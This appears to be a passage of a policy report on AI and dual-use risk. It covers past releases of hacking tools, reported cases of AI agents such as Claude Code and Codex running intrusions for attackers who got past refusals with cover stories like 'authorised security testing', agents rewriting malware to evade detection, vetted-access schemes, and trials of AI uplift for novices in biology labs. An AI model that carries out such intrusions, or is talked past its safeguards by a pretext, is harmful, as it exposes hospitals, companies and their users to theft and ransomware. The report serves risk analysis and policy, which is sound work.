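Whether those months were enough depends on how many flaws defenders repaired, not how many they found. Repairs can also help attackers. GLM-5.3 attacked Firefox using flaws revealed by fixes that its developers had published but not yet delivered to users. The model had up to 48 hours for each attack and succeeded in as little as 12, while Firefox delivers updates weekly. Ament and colleagues recommend keeping fixes private until they are ready for delivery.

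Many organisations change slowly. In The Next Web's *Open-weight AI caught the frontier on capability. On safety, it didn't*, Papadatos, who opposes open release of dangerous capabilities, argues that a ransomware gang can change its tactics in a week and a hospital cannot. Clem Delangue, who runs the model-sharing site Hugging Face, emphasises the benefits for defenders, and his company used GLM-5.2 to help defend itself during a breach. Both can be right, since a technology company with its own security staff can adopt a new model far faster than a hospital can replace its old computers.

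The delay is also shorter for defenders who don't get early access. A hospital gets no warning if it first hears of a capability when an open-weight model has it, even if a leading company found it six months earlier. Governments can help by requiring companies to share their findings, as Pilz and colleagues suggest, and by passing the warning on.

For biological threats, Pilz and colleagues suggest screening orders for synthetic DNA and controlling laboratory equipment, which could stop an attacker who already has the knowledge. These measures may take years to set up, far longer than open-weight models currently lag behind the most capable models. Restricting access to compute could give governments more time by delaying the training of new models, but it does much less once a model's weights are public.

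## Hacking tools published before AI

Long before AI systems could write or run attacks, security researchers argued over whether to release tools that attackers could use. Since the 1990s, they have packaged expert techniques into programs that a beginner can run. These programs have reduced the skill needed for an attack more than the data or computing power.

### SATAN

In the early 1990s, breaking into computers over the internet required knowing which flaws to look for. The flaws were public knowledge, but *California biker lets Satan ride out on the Internet* (Brown, 1995) reported that in practice only dedicated network administrators knew where to find the information. Security experts Dan Farmer and Wietse Venema put it into a free program called SATAN, the Security Administrator Tool for Analyzing Networks. When the user selected a target in a web browser, SATAN probed each machine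 on the target network and listed the known flaws it found, with advice on fixing them, but did not break in. Its creators wrote in *What SATAN Is* (1995) that they also had more intrusive tools but did not intend to release them to the public.

Many people expected a disaster. *Call Me Irresponsible* (Erickson, 1995) quotes the head of the US Defense Department's computer security team, who compared the release to "handing a gun to a 12-year-old". *Before MYTHOS, SATAN* (2026), a Pessimists Archive history sponsored by a free-speech group, reports that the security consultant Donn Parker thought the internet was about to be "completely wrecked". Farmer's employer, Silicon Graphics, fired him. He expected the program to cause "serious damage to some people", but believed it would make administrators more careful.

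Fisher (1995), writing for the US Energy Department's incident response team in *A Look at SATAN*, took a calmer view. He wrote that any system's safety would depend on who used SATAN on it first. Administrators could easily fix most of the flaws it looked for, although some had no satisfactory solution yet. His team also released a program that detected SATAN's scans.

Farmer and Venema released SATAN on 5 April 1995, and people downloaded it more than 10,000 times within a few weeks. A month later, Parker conceded that his predictions had not yet come true. The CERT Coordination Center, which collected reports of security incidents on the internet, counted 2,341 incidents in 1994 and 2,412 in 1995, a rise of 3% after a rise of 75% the year before. Howard (1998) examined the centre's records in *Security Incidents on the Internet* and found that incidents fell slightly in 1995. Scanning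 tools appeared in only 2.6% of the incidents recorded from 1989 to 1995.

These figures rule out severe damage to the internet, but attacks may still have increased modestly. The centre thought its count had slowed partly because victims were reporting to other teams or handling incidents themselves. Howard cites US military tests in which between one in 140 and one in eight attacks were reported, so most unsuccessful scans probably went unrecorded. He thought a severe incident was very unlikely to go unreported.

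SATAN may have done little harm because attackers already had other scanners. Two days after the release, Klaus (1995), in *SATAN ATTACKS EVERYWHERE*, mocked the predictions and listed reasons few intruders would want the program. It had crashed his machine, which had 16 megabytes of memory, and it needed other software that an intruder would have to install first. Klaus had written a rival scanner, so he had an interest in belittling SATAN. But his scanner was a real alternative, and his message announced a new version that made more checks and used less memory. SATAN was also easy to notice. One user quoted in *Quotes about SATAN* wrote that it "announces itself like a rock concert" in the log of the machine it scans.

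Administrators do not seem to have made much use of it either. In late 1996, about 20 months after the release, Farmer scanned roughly 2,200 systems for *Shall We Dust Moscow?* (1996). Most hosted prominent websites, such as those of banks and newspapers, and he picked the rest at random for comparison. In his *Conclusions and Recommendations* (1996), he estimated that 65% of the 1,734 prominent systems had serious potential flaws and that 31% were essentially wide open. The figures for the 469 random systems were 33% and 17%. No similar survey was done before the release, so the results can't show whether SATAN improved security, but many well-known flaws remained even though a free program with repair instructions was available.

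### Metasploit and published attack code

Farmer called his percentages upper limits because he had not tried to confirm that the more serious flaws existed. Metasploit, which the researcher H. D. Moore first released in 2003, can confirm that a flaw exists by exploiting it. It is a free collection of ready-made attacks that all work in much the same way. The user chooses an exploit, which is code that gets in through a particular flaw, and a payload, which is the code that runs once the exploit has succeeded. Someone who writes an exploit for a new flaw can reuse an existing payload, and the user does not need to understand how either works. Security testers use Metasploit to show that a client's machine is vulnerable, but criminals can also use it to break into that machine.

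The effect of Metasploit itself is hard to isolate, but researchers have measured the effect of published attack code in general, which people often add to tools of this kind. The most detailed measurements are in the Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction, Volume 7* (2021). Kenna Security, which sells software that helps companies decide which flaws to fix first, commissioned the study and supplied most of the data. The data covered nearly 500 organisations with 13 million machines and other assets, and the security company Fortinet contributed records of attacks.

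The study looked at 59,695 flaws published from 2017 to 2020. Attack code was public for 6.5% of them, attackers were known to have exploited 3.7%, and 1.3% fell into both groups. Attackers therefore exploited about 20% of the flaws with public code and less than 3% of those without. Among the exploited flaws, those with public code were attacked nearly 15 times as much as those without, across six times as many organisations.

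Publication did not necessarily cause all of this difference. Researchers and criminals both prefer to write attack code for flaws that are easy to exploit in popular software. Public code also makes an attack easier to recognise, so defenders may have detected more of the attacks that used it. When Cyentia compared only flaws that let an attacker run their own code remotely, the gap grew to nearly 30 times, but that comparison does not take popularity into account. The first volume of Cyentia Institute's *Prioritization to Prediction* reports more persuasive evidence, a fivefold rise in detected attacks when attack code came out. The software's popularity can't easily explain such a sudden jump, although people may sometimes publish code because attacks have already begun.

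#### Code published before the patch

Cyentia also found that when the code came out before the patch (the software maker's repair), attacks came an average of 98 days earlier, measured from the date of the patch. An earlier volume (2020), based on 473 exploited flaws, reported a shift of 47 days. Cyentia warns against reading much into the gap between the two figures, because the average grows with the length of time studied.

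A more serious problem with the 98 days is that attacks are timed from the patch, so a late patch makes them look early even if their dates don't change. Some of the shift may therefore reflect late patches rather than faster attacks.

Cyentia found no sign that early publication makes defenders act faster, although people who favour it often argue that it does. Organisations took an average of 63 days to fix flaws whose attack code came out before the patch and 53 days to fix the others. The signatures that security products use to recognise an attack also arrived more slowly when the code came first. Cyentia suspects that early publication disrupts coordination between researchers and software makers. At least part of the ten-day difference may simply be because organisations had to wait for a patch to exist.

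Cyentia concludes that publishing code before a patch helps attackers more than defenders, and suggests that this may be true of publishing it at any time. The first conclusion is reasonable, but the study tested only two alternatives, so it is less certain than the claim to have "ruled out all other hypotheses" implies. Kenna also had a commercial interest in the finding that attackers exploit few flaws and that public code helps predict which ones, because its product sorted flaws on that basis. Kenna and Cyentia worked together on all of these volumes, so their agreement is not independent confirmation.

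### Whether to release offensive tools

One argument for releasing hacking tools is that defenders need realistic tests. A successful break-in by a tester is harder to dismiss than a list of possible flaws, particularly if some may be false alarms. Some software makers also ignore private warnings until someone shows that an attack works. Secrecy may also fail, as it did when the intruder Kevin Mitnick stole an early copy of SATAN from Farmer's own computer before the public release.

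Opponents reply that turning a known flaw into a reliable attack takes skill and time, and that published code spares every later attacker this work. It saves skilled attackers some effort and may give less skilled ones an attack they could not have built. Many organisations also patch late. Cyentia estimated that even when the patch came before the attack code, it took 97 days to fix half of the vulnerable systems. Publishing working code the day after a patch therefore gives attackers about three months in which most vulnerable systems are still unpatched.

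The Cyentia figures support the opponents on speed, measuring how quickly organisations fixed flaws that had been made public. But supporters say a main benefit of publishing is that the threat of it makes software makers fix flaws they would otherwise leave for years, and the figures can't show how many flaws were fixed for that reason.

Delaying publication gives both sides part of what they want. A researcher can report a flaw privately, wait for the patch, then wait longer before publishing the details. Google's Project Zero, a team that searches for flaws in widely used software, added 30 days to its waiting period so that organisations could install the patch first. Cyentia welcomed the change. The threat of publication still puts pressure on the software maker, and testers still get the code, but later.

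### Cobalt Strike

A tool's owner can restrict who gets it instead of delaying its release. Cobalt Strike, released in 2012, imitates an intruder who already has access to a company's network, so that the company can test whether its staff would notice. Its owner, Fortra, sells it only to customers it has vetted.

According to the UK's National Crime Agency, criminals have downloaded pirated copies of Cobalt Strike, a commercial security-testing program, from illegal marketplaces since the mid-2010s, and it became their "go-to" tool for breaking into networks. They typically send an email that tricks the victim into installing a small component called Beacon, which gives them remote access. They can then steal data or install ransomware, which locks a victim's files until the victim pays. The legal version comes with free guides and training videos for customers, and the agency says these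 also let criminals use the program with little skill or money.

Microsoft's *Stopping cybercriminals from abusing security tools* (2023) links pirated copies of Cobalt Strike to more than 68 ransomware attacks on healthcare organisations in over 19 countries. Axios' *Microsoft and cybersecurity firm Fortra go after top hacking tool* (2023) reports that the Conti gang tried to use the program against Ireland's public health service in 2021.

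In March 2023 a US court allowed Microsoft, Fortra and an association of healthcare organisations to seize domain names that criminals used to store and share malicious copies of the program. In June 2024 the National Crime Agency led an international operation against 690 copies running at 129 internet providers in 27 countries. Within a week, the police and the providers had taken down 593 of them.

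Fortra's *Stopping Cybercriminals from Abusing Cobalt Strike* (2025) reports that the number of unauthorised copies seen in use fell by 80% over two years. The timing suggests that the crackdown caused much of the drop. But the figure comes from the company that sells Cobalt Strike, and it covers only that program. Criminals who stopped using it may have switched to other tools, in which case the number of attacks would have fallen by much less.

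Vetting buyers still had some value. The pirated copies were mostly older versions, so vetting may have kept the newest features from criminals for a while. It also meant that criminals had no right to use the program, which gave Fortra grounds to go to court. The makers of a free tool such as Metasploit could not easily do the same, because they let anyone use it. Even so, the court order came years after criminals had adopted the program, and the police operation took two and a half years to prepare.

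### Firesheep and flaws that one company can fix

Firesheep exposed a flaw that each affected website could fix for all its users. By contrast, thousands of administrators had to fix the problems SATAN found, and no single repair could have protected every network against Cobalt Strike.

When someone logs in to a website, the site sends their browser a cookie, which is a short piece of text. The browser returns it with every later request so the user doesn't have to log in again. In 2010, many large sites encrypted the login page but not the pages after it, so anyone on the same open Wi-Fi network as the user could copy the cookie and use the account without the password. A researcher told Krebs (2010) that experts had discussed this attack since at least 2003. However, carrying it out took some technical knowledge.

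In October 2010, the software developers Eric Butler and Ian Gallagher presented Firesheep at a security conference. The free extension for the Firefox browser let users hijack sessions with a click. It worked on 26 sites, including Facebook and Twitter, according to Netcraft's *Firesheep brings session hijacking to the masses*. In their talk, *Firesheep* (2010), Butler and Gallagher justified the release by saying that companies had known about the problem and ignored it for years.

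Users could do little to protect themselves. Schneier (2010) explained that the whole session had to be encrypted, not just the login. On Facebook, only the company could fix the gaps in encryption. One reader commented on Schneier's blog that forcing the site to use encryption disabled its chat, and that almost any link led back to an unencrypted page.

Facebook and Twitter later encrypted whole sessions by default. Firesheep added to the pressure on them, but it is hard to say how much. Google had already made encryption the default for Gmail at the start of 2010, and Netcraft notes that better hardware was making encryption cheaper for everyone. Firesheep probably sped up a change already under way. Until the sites acted, it also exposed their users, who had no say in its release, to anyone curious in a café.

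The Cyentia data fit the same pattern. Organisations fixed half of their Google and Microsoft flaws in about 22 days, but took around 900 days to fix half of those in Linux and SAP's business software. Over two years, repairs to Google and Microsoft products stayed ahead of attacks throughout, while repairs to WordPress and products from the industrial manufacturer Siemens stayed ahead for only three months. Cyentia attributes Google and Microsoft's better results to frequent automatic updates and well-established arrangements for working with researchers. The comparison is indirect because it covers flaws with and without published attack code, and factory equipment is harder to update than a browser for many other reasons.

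Publishing an attack therefore seems to help most when one party can fix the flaw for everyone but has been slow to do so, and least when thousands of organisations must each install a fix, because the slowest stay exposed to a tool that anyone can now run. Even a central fix takes time to reach users, as shown by the attacks on Firefox between the publication of a fix and the next weekly update.

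## AI agents that carry out hacking tasks

Metasploit users did not have to write attack code, but they still had to choose a suitable attack, aim it at the right machine and work out what to do when it failed. AI agents can now do much of this. An agent is a language model with access to tools such as a command line and a web browser. It takes a step towards a goal, reads the result and picks the next step, sometimes for hours without help. Agents therefore reduce both the knowledge an attacker needs and the work each target takes.

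### Ability without skill

Schneier (2026), in *Once, Cyberattacks Required Great Skill. AI Is Changing That*, describes the fall in required knowledge as a widening gap between skill and ability. For most of history, people could do only what they had learned to do. Computers changed that, allowing "script kiddies" to run attack programs they did not understand. Schneier thinks AI is widening the gap much faster, and that people who gain abilities without training may be less restrained. He argues that all doctors know how to poison someone, but few commit murder because their long training also gives them a moral code. This argument is weaker for hacking, since criminal gangs and intelligence services have long found trained people willing to break into systems.

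A 2016 break-in at Uber shows how much a shortage of labour can limit attackers. *The Script Kiddy Bar Has Been Lowered* (Sanabria, 2026) recounts how two criminals hired a programmer to test leaked passwords on GitHub, a site where companies store program code. The programmer found more than 100,000 working logins. The pair ranked the companies these logins opened by popularity. They broke into Uber, which ranked first, and had time to use only one other login before their arrest.

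The two criminals could buy the skill they lacked, but they could not work through the list. Sanabria concludes that an ordinary company faced little risk because there were far more easy targets than attackers. One case can't prove this, and the pair may have preferred a famous victim to a thousand obscure ones. Still, nearly all of the companies on the list escaped without having defended themselves. An agent that worked through such a list would remove the protection they got from the shortage of attackers, even if it knew nothing that its users didn't.

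### Attackers with little skill

In early 2026, a Russian-speaking person or small group broke into more than 600 firewalls (devices that control traffic into a network) in over 55 countries in under six weeks. AWS's *AI-augmented threat actor accesses FortiGate devices at scale* (2026) rates their skill as low to medium. They looked for devices that anyone on the internet could reach and tried common passwords, without exploiting any flaw in the firewalls.

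Commercial AI models wrote most of the group's programs and planned its attacks step by step. The attackers still had to carry out the plans themselves, and they usually could not adapt them when something went wrong. When they met up-to-date software or stronger defences, they moved on to an easier victim. Amazon learned this because the attackers had left their plans, programs and victims' data on a server that anyone could open. The attackers recorded repeated failures in their own notes. AI therefore made up for their lack of workers much more than for their lack of knowledge.

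A second attacker got further with less skill. Help Net Security's *Low-skilled attacker used Claude, Codex to breach 14 companies* (2026) describes more than 1,000 sessions that the research group OALABS recovered. The attacker gave vague instructions to two programming agents, mostly Claude Code but also Codex. Claude looked for weaknesses, wrote attack code and collected the data, while the attacker mainly contributed the claim that the work was authorised security testing. Claude refused only nine times and Codex once, mostly when the attacker asked how to make money from the stolen data.

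The logs contain no evidence that the attacker made any. The logs survived because the attacker was working from someone else's server, and its owner found the files. The attacker had also asked Claude to edit a résumé containing their full name. Unlike the firewall group, this attacker let an agent carry out the attack instead of following its written plan, which may explain why a lack of knowledge was less of an obstacle.

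Sanabria describes even less skilled criminals, who used Cairn, a free program that directs AI models towards a goal. The consulting firm NorForge could watch them because they had forgotten to secure Cairn. Some succeeded by typing little more than "fetch credit cards". About 90% of attempts failed, and most of the successful ones exploited basic errors that the victims could have avoided.

All three cases came to light because the attackers were careless. The cases are good evidence of what people with little skill can now do, but they are not evidence of how common such attackers are, because more careful novices would not appear among them.

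### Criminals and spies with more skill

For skilled attackers, agents mainly save labour. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) describes one criminal whose campaign may have affected at least 17 organisations in a month, including healthcare providers and emergency services. Claude Code searched for ways in, chose which data to steal and studied the victims' finances to set ransoms of $75,000 to $500,000. The criminal supplied a cover story and a file of preferred methods, which suggests some previous knowledge.

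In November, Anthropic's *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025) attributed a larger operation to a Chinese state-sponsored group. The group targeted about 30 organisations and broke into a small number of them. Anthropic estimates that Claude did 80–90% of the work. People chose the targets, built the system that directed Claude and made perhaps four to six important decisions in each campaign. They also had to check Claude's results, because it sometimes invented passwords or presented public information as secret.

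Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers cases from December 2025 to August 2026:

- A group that Anthropic links to Russian espionage targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. When security software recognised one of the group's programs, its agents altered the program until it passed unnoticed. People chose the targets and adjusted the agents' instructions.
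- A Chinese-speaking team that included two computer science undergraduates kept agents searching for unknown flaws around the clock. One search produced more than a dozen possible flaws in a month. The team members did more of the work themselves once they were inside a network.
- A lone activist tried to get into 42 organisations, mainly connected with European politics, and reached the internal systems of at least 14. Claude helped to write the attack code and a search engine for the stolen personal data.

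Anthropic knows of these cases because the attackers used its models, so it could examine their requests. It sees much less of what they did elsewhere, and it picked the most notable cases rather than typical ones.

Anthropic overstates the change when it concludes that criminals and state groups now differ mainly in intent, not sophistication. The firewall group had AI help throughout and still failed against well-protected systems. In Communications of the ACM's *AI Empowers Novices to Launch Cyberattacks*, the security researcher Ersin Uzun also points out that an attack on industrial equipment requires detailed knowledge of the particular site, which an AI tool may not have.

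Other reports emphasise speed. Axios' *AI-powered cybercrime is getting easier* (2026) reports that one hacker automated most of a ransomware attack, including the negotiation with the victim. Muncaster's *AI Is Making Attacks Cheaper, Faster and More Covert, Says ReliaQuest* (2026) reports the security company's finding that AI made attacks cheaper and faster but did not fundamentally change how intruders work. eSecurity Planet's *Russian-Speaking Hackers Used Cursor AI in Attacks on Seven Companies, Report Says* describes experienced criminals who used agents to eliminate slow manual steps.

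*Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) covers the largest set of cases, 832 accounts that Anthropic banned between March 2025 and March 2026. It scores each account for risk based on the person behind it, the help Claude gave and the possible harm. The share rated medium risk or higher rose from 33% in the first half of that period to 56% in the second. The attackers' technical skill correlated only weakly with the rest of the score (0.28, where 1 is a perfect correlation).

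This fits the idea that ability now depends less on skill. However, the score measures how worrying a case looks, not whether an attack succeeded, and Guru and colleagues accept that better detection may explain part of the rise. Most people in the sample were still using AI to prepare for attacks. Only 54 of the 832 used it to move between machines inside a victim's network, and they had the highest average scores.

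### The cost of each target

Evaluations of hacking agents commonly measure the most an agent can do with a generous budget (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, *Beyond Success Rate*, 2026). The cost of each success is more useful for judging whether attackers will bother with small victims. Wiz Research and Irregular's *Testing AI Agents on Web Security Challenges* estimates that cost for ten practice websites with flaws modelled on real incidents. Each site contained a secret code, and retrieving it proved that the agent had broken in.

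Agents built on three leading models of 2025 solved nine of the ten hacking tasks. Including failed attempts, each success cost less than $1 for six of the tasks and between $1 and $10 for the other three. When the agents had to look for targets across a whole domain, they solved fewer tasks and each success cost 2 to 2.5 times as much. That was still between $1 and $10, which would hardly discourage an attacker.

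Goldman (2026), in *AI has made hacking cheap. That changes everything for business*, contrasts a cost of under $50 for AI agents with almost $100,000 for human researchers. The higher figure seems to come from the rewards that companies paid for reports of the original flaws. The eight rewards in the study add up to $92,300, including $12,000 for the challenge that no agent solved. A reward reflects what a report is worth to the company and is a poor measure of how long the researcher worked. The study also covers a real incident in which a person found the cause in about five minutes, after an agent had spent an hour and some 500 actions on the wrong part of the system.

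The laboratory figures also leave out the cost of building the agent, adapting it to a target and paying someone to direct it. Sanabria's figures for Cairn, which come from real attacks, are $4.17 per target and about $50 per success. That is several times the laboratory cost, but still small compared with the value of a company's customer records.

Irregular's *Offense at Scale* argues that such prices end "attacker scarcity". A software company with 50 employees used to be safe from expert intruders because they had better targets, but cheap attacks make it worth attacking. Irregular tests models for AI companies and Wiz sells cloud security, so both benefit when businesses worry about AI attacks. The Uber and Cairn cases support the argument for easy targets, but they don't show that expert attacks on well-defended companies have become equally cheap.

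Irregular also expects attackers to gain more than defenders, because an attacker can pick the weakest point while a defender must protect every point. Garg and Dev (2024), in *Artificial Intelligence and the New Economics of Cyberattacks*, predict the opposite. They reason that attackers already had this advantage, so AI should help them less than it helps defenders. Neither argument is conclusive, because Garg and Dev assume diminishing returns without measuring them, and Irregular's point about weak spots was just as true before AI.

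### RSA-896

The same saving of labour can make specialist work feasible for people who are already highly skilled. RSA encryption relies on the difficulty of finding the two prime numbers that multiply to give a large number. Researchers test this difficulty by trying to factor the RSA challenge numbers, and from 2020 the largest one publicly factored was 829 bits long.

The record for factoring RSA numbers fell twice in 16 days in September 2026, according to PostQuantum.com's *RSA-896 Factored With Claude, 16 Days After RSA-260*. Eric Lu of the coding company Cognition factored an 862-bit number with its agent Devin, and Stephen Weis of Anthropic then factored an 896-bit number with Claude. The agents adapted existing open-source software to run on graphics processors and ran it on idle machines. Because the software and machines already existed, the earlier obstacle was apparently a lack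 of expert labour to combine them.

A novice could not easily have done this. Both people worked for AI companies and had access to a great deal of computing power. But Weis warned that many organisations with large numbers of graphics processors could now break 1,024-bit keys. Defenders can switch to longer keys, which is easy on a modern website but much harder in old equipment that nobody updates.

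### Finding flaws and repairing them

Defenders can use agents to find flaws before attackers do, but they also need to repair them. DARPA, a US defence research agency, tested both tasks in its AI Cyber Challenge. Teams had to build systems that found and repaired flaws in real open-source programs without human help, according to *SoK* (2026), a review of the competition.

For the final in August 2025, the organisers planted 70 flaws in 54 million lines of code. According to DARPA, the systems found 54 of the planted flaws and repaired 43. They also found 18 flaws that nobody had planted and repaired 11. DARPA's *AIxCC Main Stage Presentation* shows that all 11 were in Java programs. Six of the 18 were in C, according to ARPA-H's *Challenge showcases AI’s power to secure America’s health care*, and the systems repaired none of those.

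DARPA reports that the share of planted flaws found rose from 37% in the semifinal to 86% in the final a year later, and the share repaired rose from 25% to 68%. However, the final's counts of 54 found and 43 repaired out of 70 are only 77% and 61%. DARPA's percentages for the final would fit a total of 63, so they may leave out seven of the planted flaws.

DARPA's average cost of $152 is for any successful task, which could be demonstrating that a flaw existed, repairing one, or assessing a reported flaw. The cost per repaired flaw was about $6,600, because the teams spent $359,000 on computing and AI models and repaired 54 flaws, both planted and unplanted. A single defender would probably pay less, because seven teams were working on the same programs.

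| Work | Reported cost per success | What the figure leaves out |
|---|---|---|
| Attacking a practice website (Wiz Research and Irregular) | Under $1 to $10 | Building the agent and paying someone to direct it |
| Attacking real companies with Cairn (Sanabria) | About $50 | Turning stolen data into money |
| A task in the AI Cyber Challenge (DARPA) | About $152 | Building the system and getting users to install repairs |

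The defensive figure is the highest, but one repair can protect everyone who uses the program, while an attacker has to pay again for each victim. Defenders also need more reliable results than attackers do. Wiz and Irregular found that without a secret code to confirm success, agents reported false flaws and exaggerated minor ones. An attacker can try each suggestion and ignore the failures, but defenders have to check every report, and a bad repair can break a working program.

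Anthropic's Project Glasswing gave defenders the advantage of a stronger model through early access to Claude Mythos Preview. But software maintainers still had to check the more than 10,000 flaws the project found, release fixes and persuade users to install them.

Installing repairs is the slowest part of fixing vulnerabilities. In the AI Cyber Challenge, a repair took 45 minutes on average, whereas organisations in the Cyentia study took 97 days to fix half of their vulnerable systems. If that delay is still typical, writing repairs faster will help most organisations very little. They would gain more from AI that tested whether an update was safe to install, or from software that updated itself.

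The attackers got into the 600 firewalls through weak passwords, so better software patches would not have helped the owners either. A software maker cannot fix weak passwords for all its customers at once, but it can reject common passwords or require a second check at login. An AI agent could also search a company's network for mistakes like these cheaply if the company has someone to run the agent and act on the results.

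### Early access for vetted defenders

AI companies have trouble telling attackers from defenders by their requests. The attacker in the OALABS case claimed to be a security tester, as thousands of real testers do every day. The OALABS researchers argue that refusing more requests would hurt defenders most, because attackers could switch to less restricted models. Vetting is meant to avoid this problem. The company checks who the user is, so it can accept a risky request from a known security team and refuse the same request from a stranger.

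OpenAI's scheme is called Trusted Access for Cyber. Anthropic sends some risky requests through a Cyber Verification Program. It also offers one model in two forms. According to its *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026), anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research can apply for Mythos.

Vetting can fail when someone attacks systems as well as defending them, because that person might look like a defender on an application form. One of the Chinese undergraduates had been an intern at a security company and was applying for a job at another. A criminal in Anthropic's 2026 cases had broken into and extorted two companies, and claimed to have collected rewards of $2,000 and $5,000 for reporting flaws to them.

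Attackers can also steal a vetted customer's access. The lone activist ran a month-long campaign using stolen keys, the codes that let a program use a customer's AI account. Another group attacked about 30 AI companies in four days, hoping to reach an unreleased Claude model. Anthropic says every attempt failed. A vetting scheme therefore depends on both whom the company approves and how well those customers protect their accounts.

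The organisations that most need help may never apply for access. A small clinic with no security staff has nobody to fill in the form or use the model, and a volunteer who maintains a popular program may have no employer to vouch for them. They can still benefit if an approved company finds flaws in the software they use. But this doesn't help the clinic if its weakness is an old password or an update it never installed.

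Reserving the strongest AI models for defenders does little to stop attacks that weaker models can already carry out. Anthropic found no malicious hacking with Fable or Mythos models in the period its 2026 report covers, which is encouraging, although its investigators may have missed some. Attackers carried out every hacking operation in that report with weaker Claude models. Some attackers don't use Claude at all. Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, recovered a session in which an agent using a DeepSeek model chose a known flaw, listed 84 systems that might have it and identified one that was vulnerable. The team found no human instructions after the first.

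For attacks that do need the strongest models, the head start lasts months. Schneier considers open models already as good as the leading ones, but hacking tests show them four to seven months behind. The gap between Mythos Preview and GLM-5.3 was five months. If a patch came out two months into a head start of that length, and organisations installed it at the pace Cyentia measured, about half of the vulnerable systems would still be exposed at the end. The share would be much lower for Google and Microsoft products, which organisations patch much faster.

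## AI help for novices in biology

An AI agent can break into a company's network entirely by computer, but most laboratory work in biology still has to be done by hand. AI may therefore reduce the knowledge a beginner needs without much reducing the practice they need. In February 2026, two research teams published studies of how much AI models from around mid-2025 helped novices. One was a laboratory trial, and the other had novices answer written questions and solve biology problems on a computer. The models helped much more with the computer work.

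### Written knowledge and bench skill

Biologists can write down some of what they know, such as how long to heat a sample. Other knowledge, which researchers call tacit, comes from practice in the laboratory. It includes a steady hand, the habit of keeping things sterile and a sense of when cells look unhealthy.

In *Rethinking the De-skilling Narrative in AI and Biological Weapons Policy*, Ben Ouagrham-Gormley argues that threat assessments put too much weight on written instructions. A Soviet factory, for example, received detailed instructions and samples for a biological weapon designed elsewhere, yet took five years to produce it. The staff could fill the gaps in their knowledge only after the designers came to work beside them, and adapting the method to local equipment and conditions took years of further testing. Ben Ouagrham-Gormley expects instructions from AI to have the same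 limits, because a novice cannot tell whether they are correct, and even correct instructions do not provide hands-on skill.

In *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak reply that the term “tacit knowledge” lumps together skills of very different difficulty. They work with SecureBio, which studies biological risks. They estimate that a beginner can learn basic manual techniques in days with supervision and in weeks without it, while learning to diagnose an unfamiliar failure takes years. They note that US universities awarded about 131,500 biology degrees in 2022 and that some teenagers do genetic experiments at home. They also think the simplest route to causing harm needs only the basic skills.

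Neither example shows how far a beginner could get alone, with an AI model in place of a teacher. The Soviet factory was trying to manufacture a weapon, which takes far more than succeeding at one experiment, and most biology students have teachers.

### Designing a trial

A randomised trial can directly test whether AI helps novices with biology tasks. Researchers recruit people with little experience, randomly assign them to work with or without AI, and compare how many in each group succeed at the same tasks. Random assignment makes the groups similar on average in talent and motivation, so a large difference in success probably comes from the AI. Both groups need internet access, because an attacker without AI would still have it.

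A trial of whether AI helps novices needs a task hard enough to leave room for improvement. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* describes a pilot trial with ten employees of Los Alamos National Laboratory who had never worked in a biology laboratory. Within two attempts, three of the five people with only the internet finished the task, compared with four of the five who also had ChatGPT o1. Ten people are too few to show whether the AI made a difference, and experts helped participants who got stuck. The Los Alamos team recommends choosing a task that hardly anyone can finish without AI and dividing it into parts, so that someone who fails one part can still attempt the next.

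However, if hardly anyone finishes in either group, the trial can miss a real effect. This happened in the largest trial so far.

### The Active Site trial

The research group Active Site ran its trial in Cambridge, Massachusetts, from June to August 2025. *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports that 153 people took part, most of them undergraduates. About half came from biological fields, but none had more than two weeks of relevant laboratory experience. Participants could attend 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks.

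The study randomly assigned 76 participants to use only the internet, with AI tools blocked, and 77 to use both the internet and the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. At first these included Claude Opus 4, Gemini 2.5 and o3. GPT-5 became available in the last weeks and Claude Opus 4.1 in the last days. The models ran without the safety classifiers that normally block dangerous requests. All participants had four hours of training in how to use AI before they were assigned to a group.

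Participants worked on five tasks that together modelled how a laboratory makes a virus from a known genetic sequence. They received goals and safety training, but no instructions or other teaching. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group a sample came from. The researchers registered their main measure in advance, how many participants completed all three core tasks.

Four people in the AI group (5.2%) and five in the internet group (6.6%) finished. The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the internet group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. If the internet group's rate is taken as 6.6%, that interval corresponds to an AI group rate of anywhere from under 2% to about 17%. Hong and colleagues had planned the trial assuming that 19% of the internet group and 40% of the AI group would finish. With so few finishers, the trial had only about a 36% chance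 of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The result is good evidence against a very large effect, but not against a moderate one.

AI seems to have helped most with growing cells. In the AI group, 68.8% succeeded, compared with 55.3% in the internet group, and the AI group succeeded about six days earlier on average. The difference in success rates narrowly missed statistical significance, but it was significant (79.7% against 62.5%) among the 128 people who attended nearly every session. Excluding dropouts can bias a comparison, though here the two groups lost almost the same number. Testing several tasks also made it more likely that one would look significant by chance.

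The AI group also got further through the tasks, with more completions on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked. In an analysis added afterwards, the researchers combined all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task 1.42 times as likely, with a 95% range of 0.74 to 2.62.

Experts and people with strong forecasting records had expected a larger effect, predicting that 12% of the internet group and 27% of the AI group would complete the core tasks. According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*, forecasters thought a human-caused outbreak would be twice as likely if a future repeat of the trial found a fivefold uplift. The 2025 results make an effect that large unlikely for the models tested.

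Such trials are slow. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, reports that this one cost $1.9 million and took four people more than a year. AI companies released four leading models while the trial was running.

### Novices answering questions

*LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks* (Zhang, Knight and colleagues, 2026) tested knowledge of biology without any lab work. The team, mainly from SecureBio and the data company Scale AI, used eight sets of difficult questions and computer-based problems. Participants could spend up to 13 hours on the longest.

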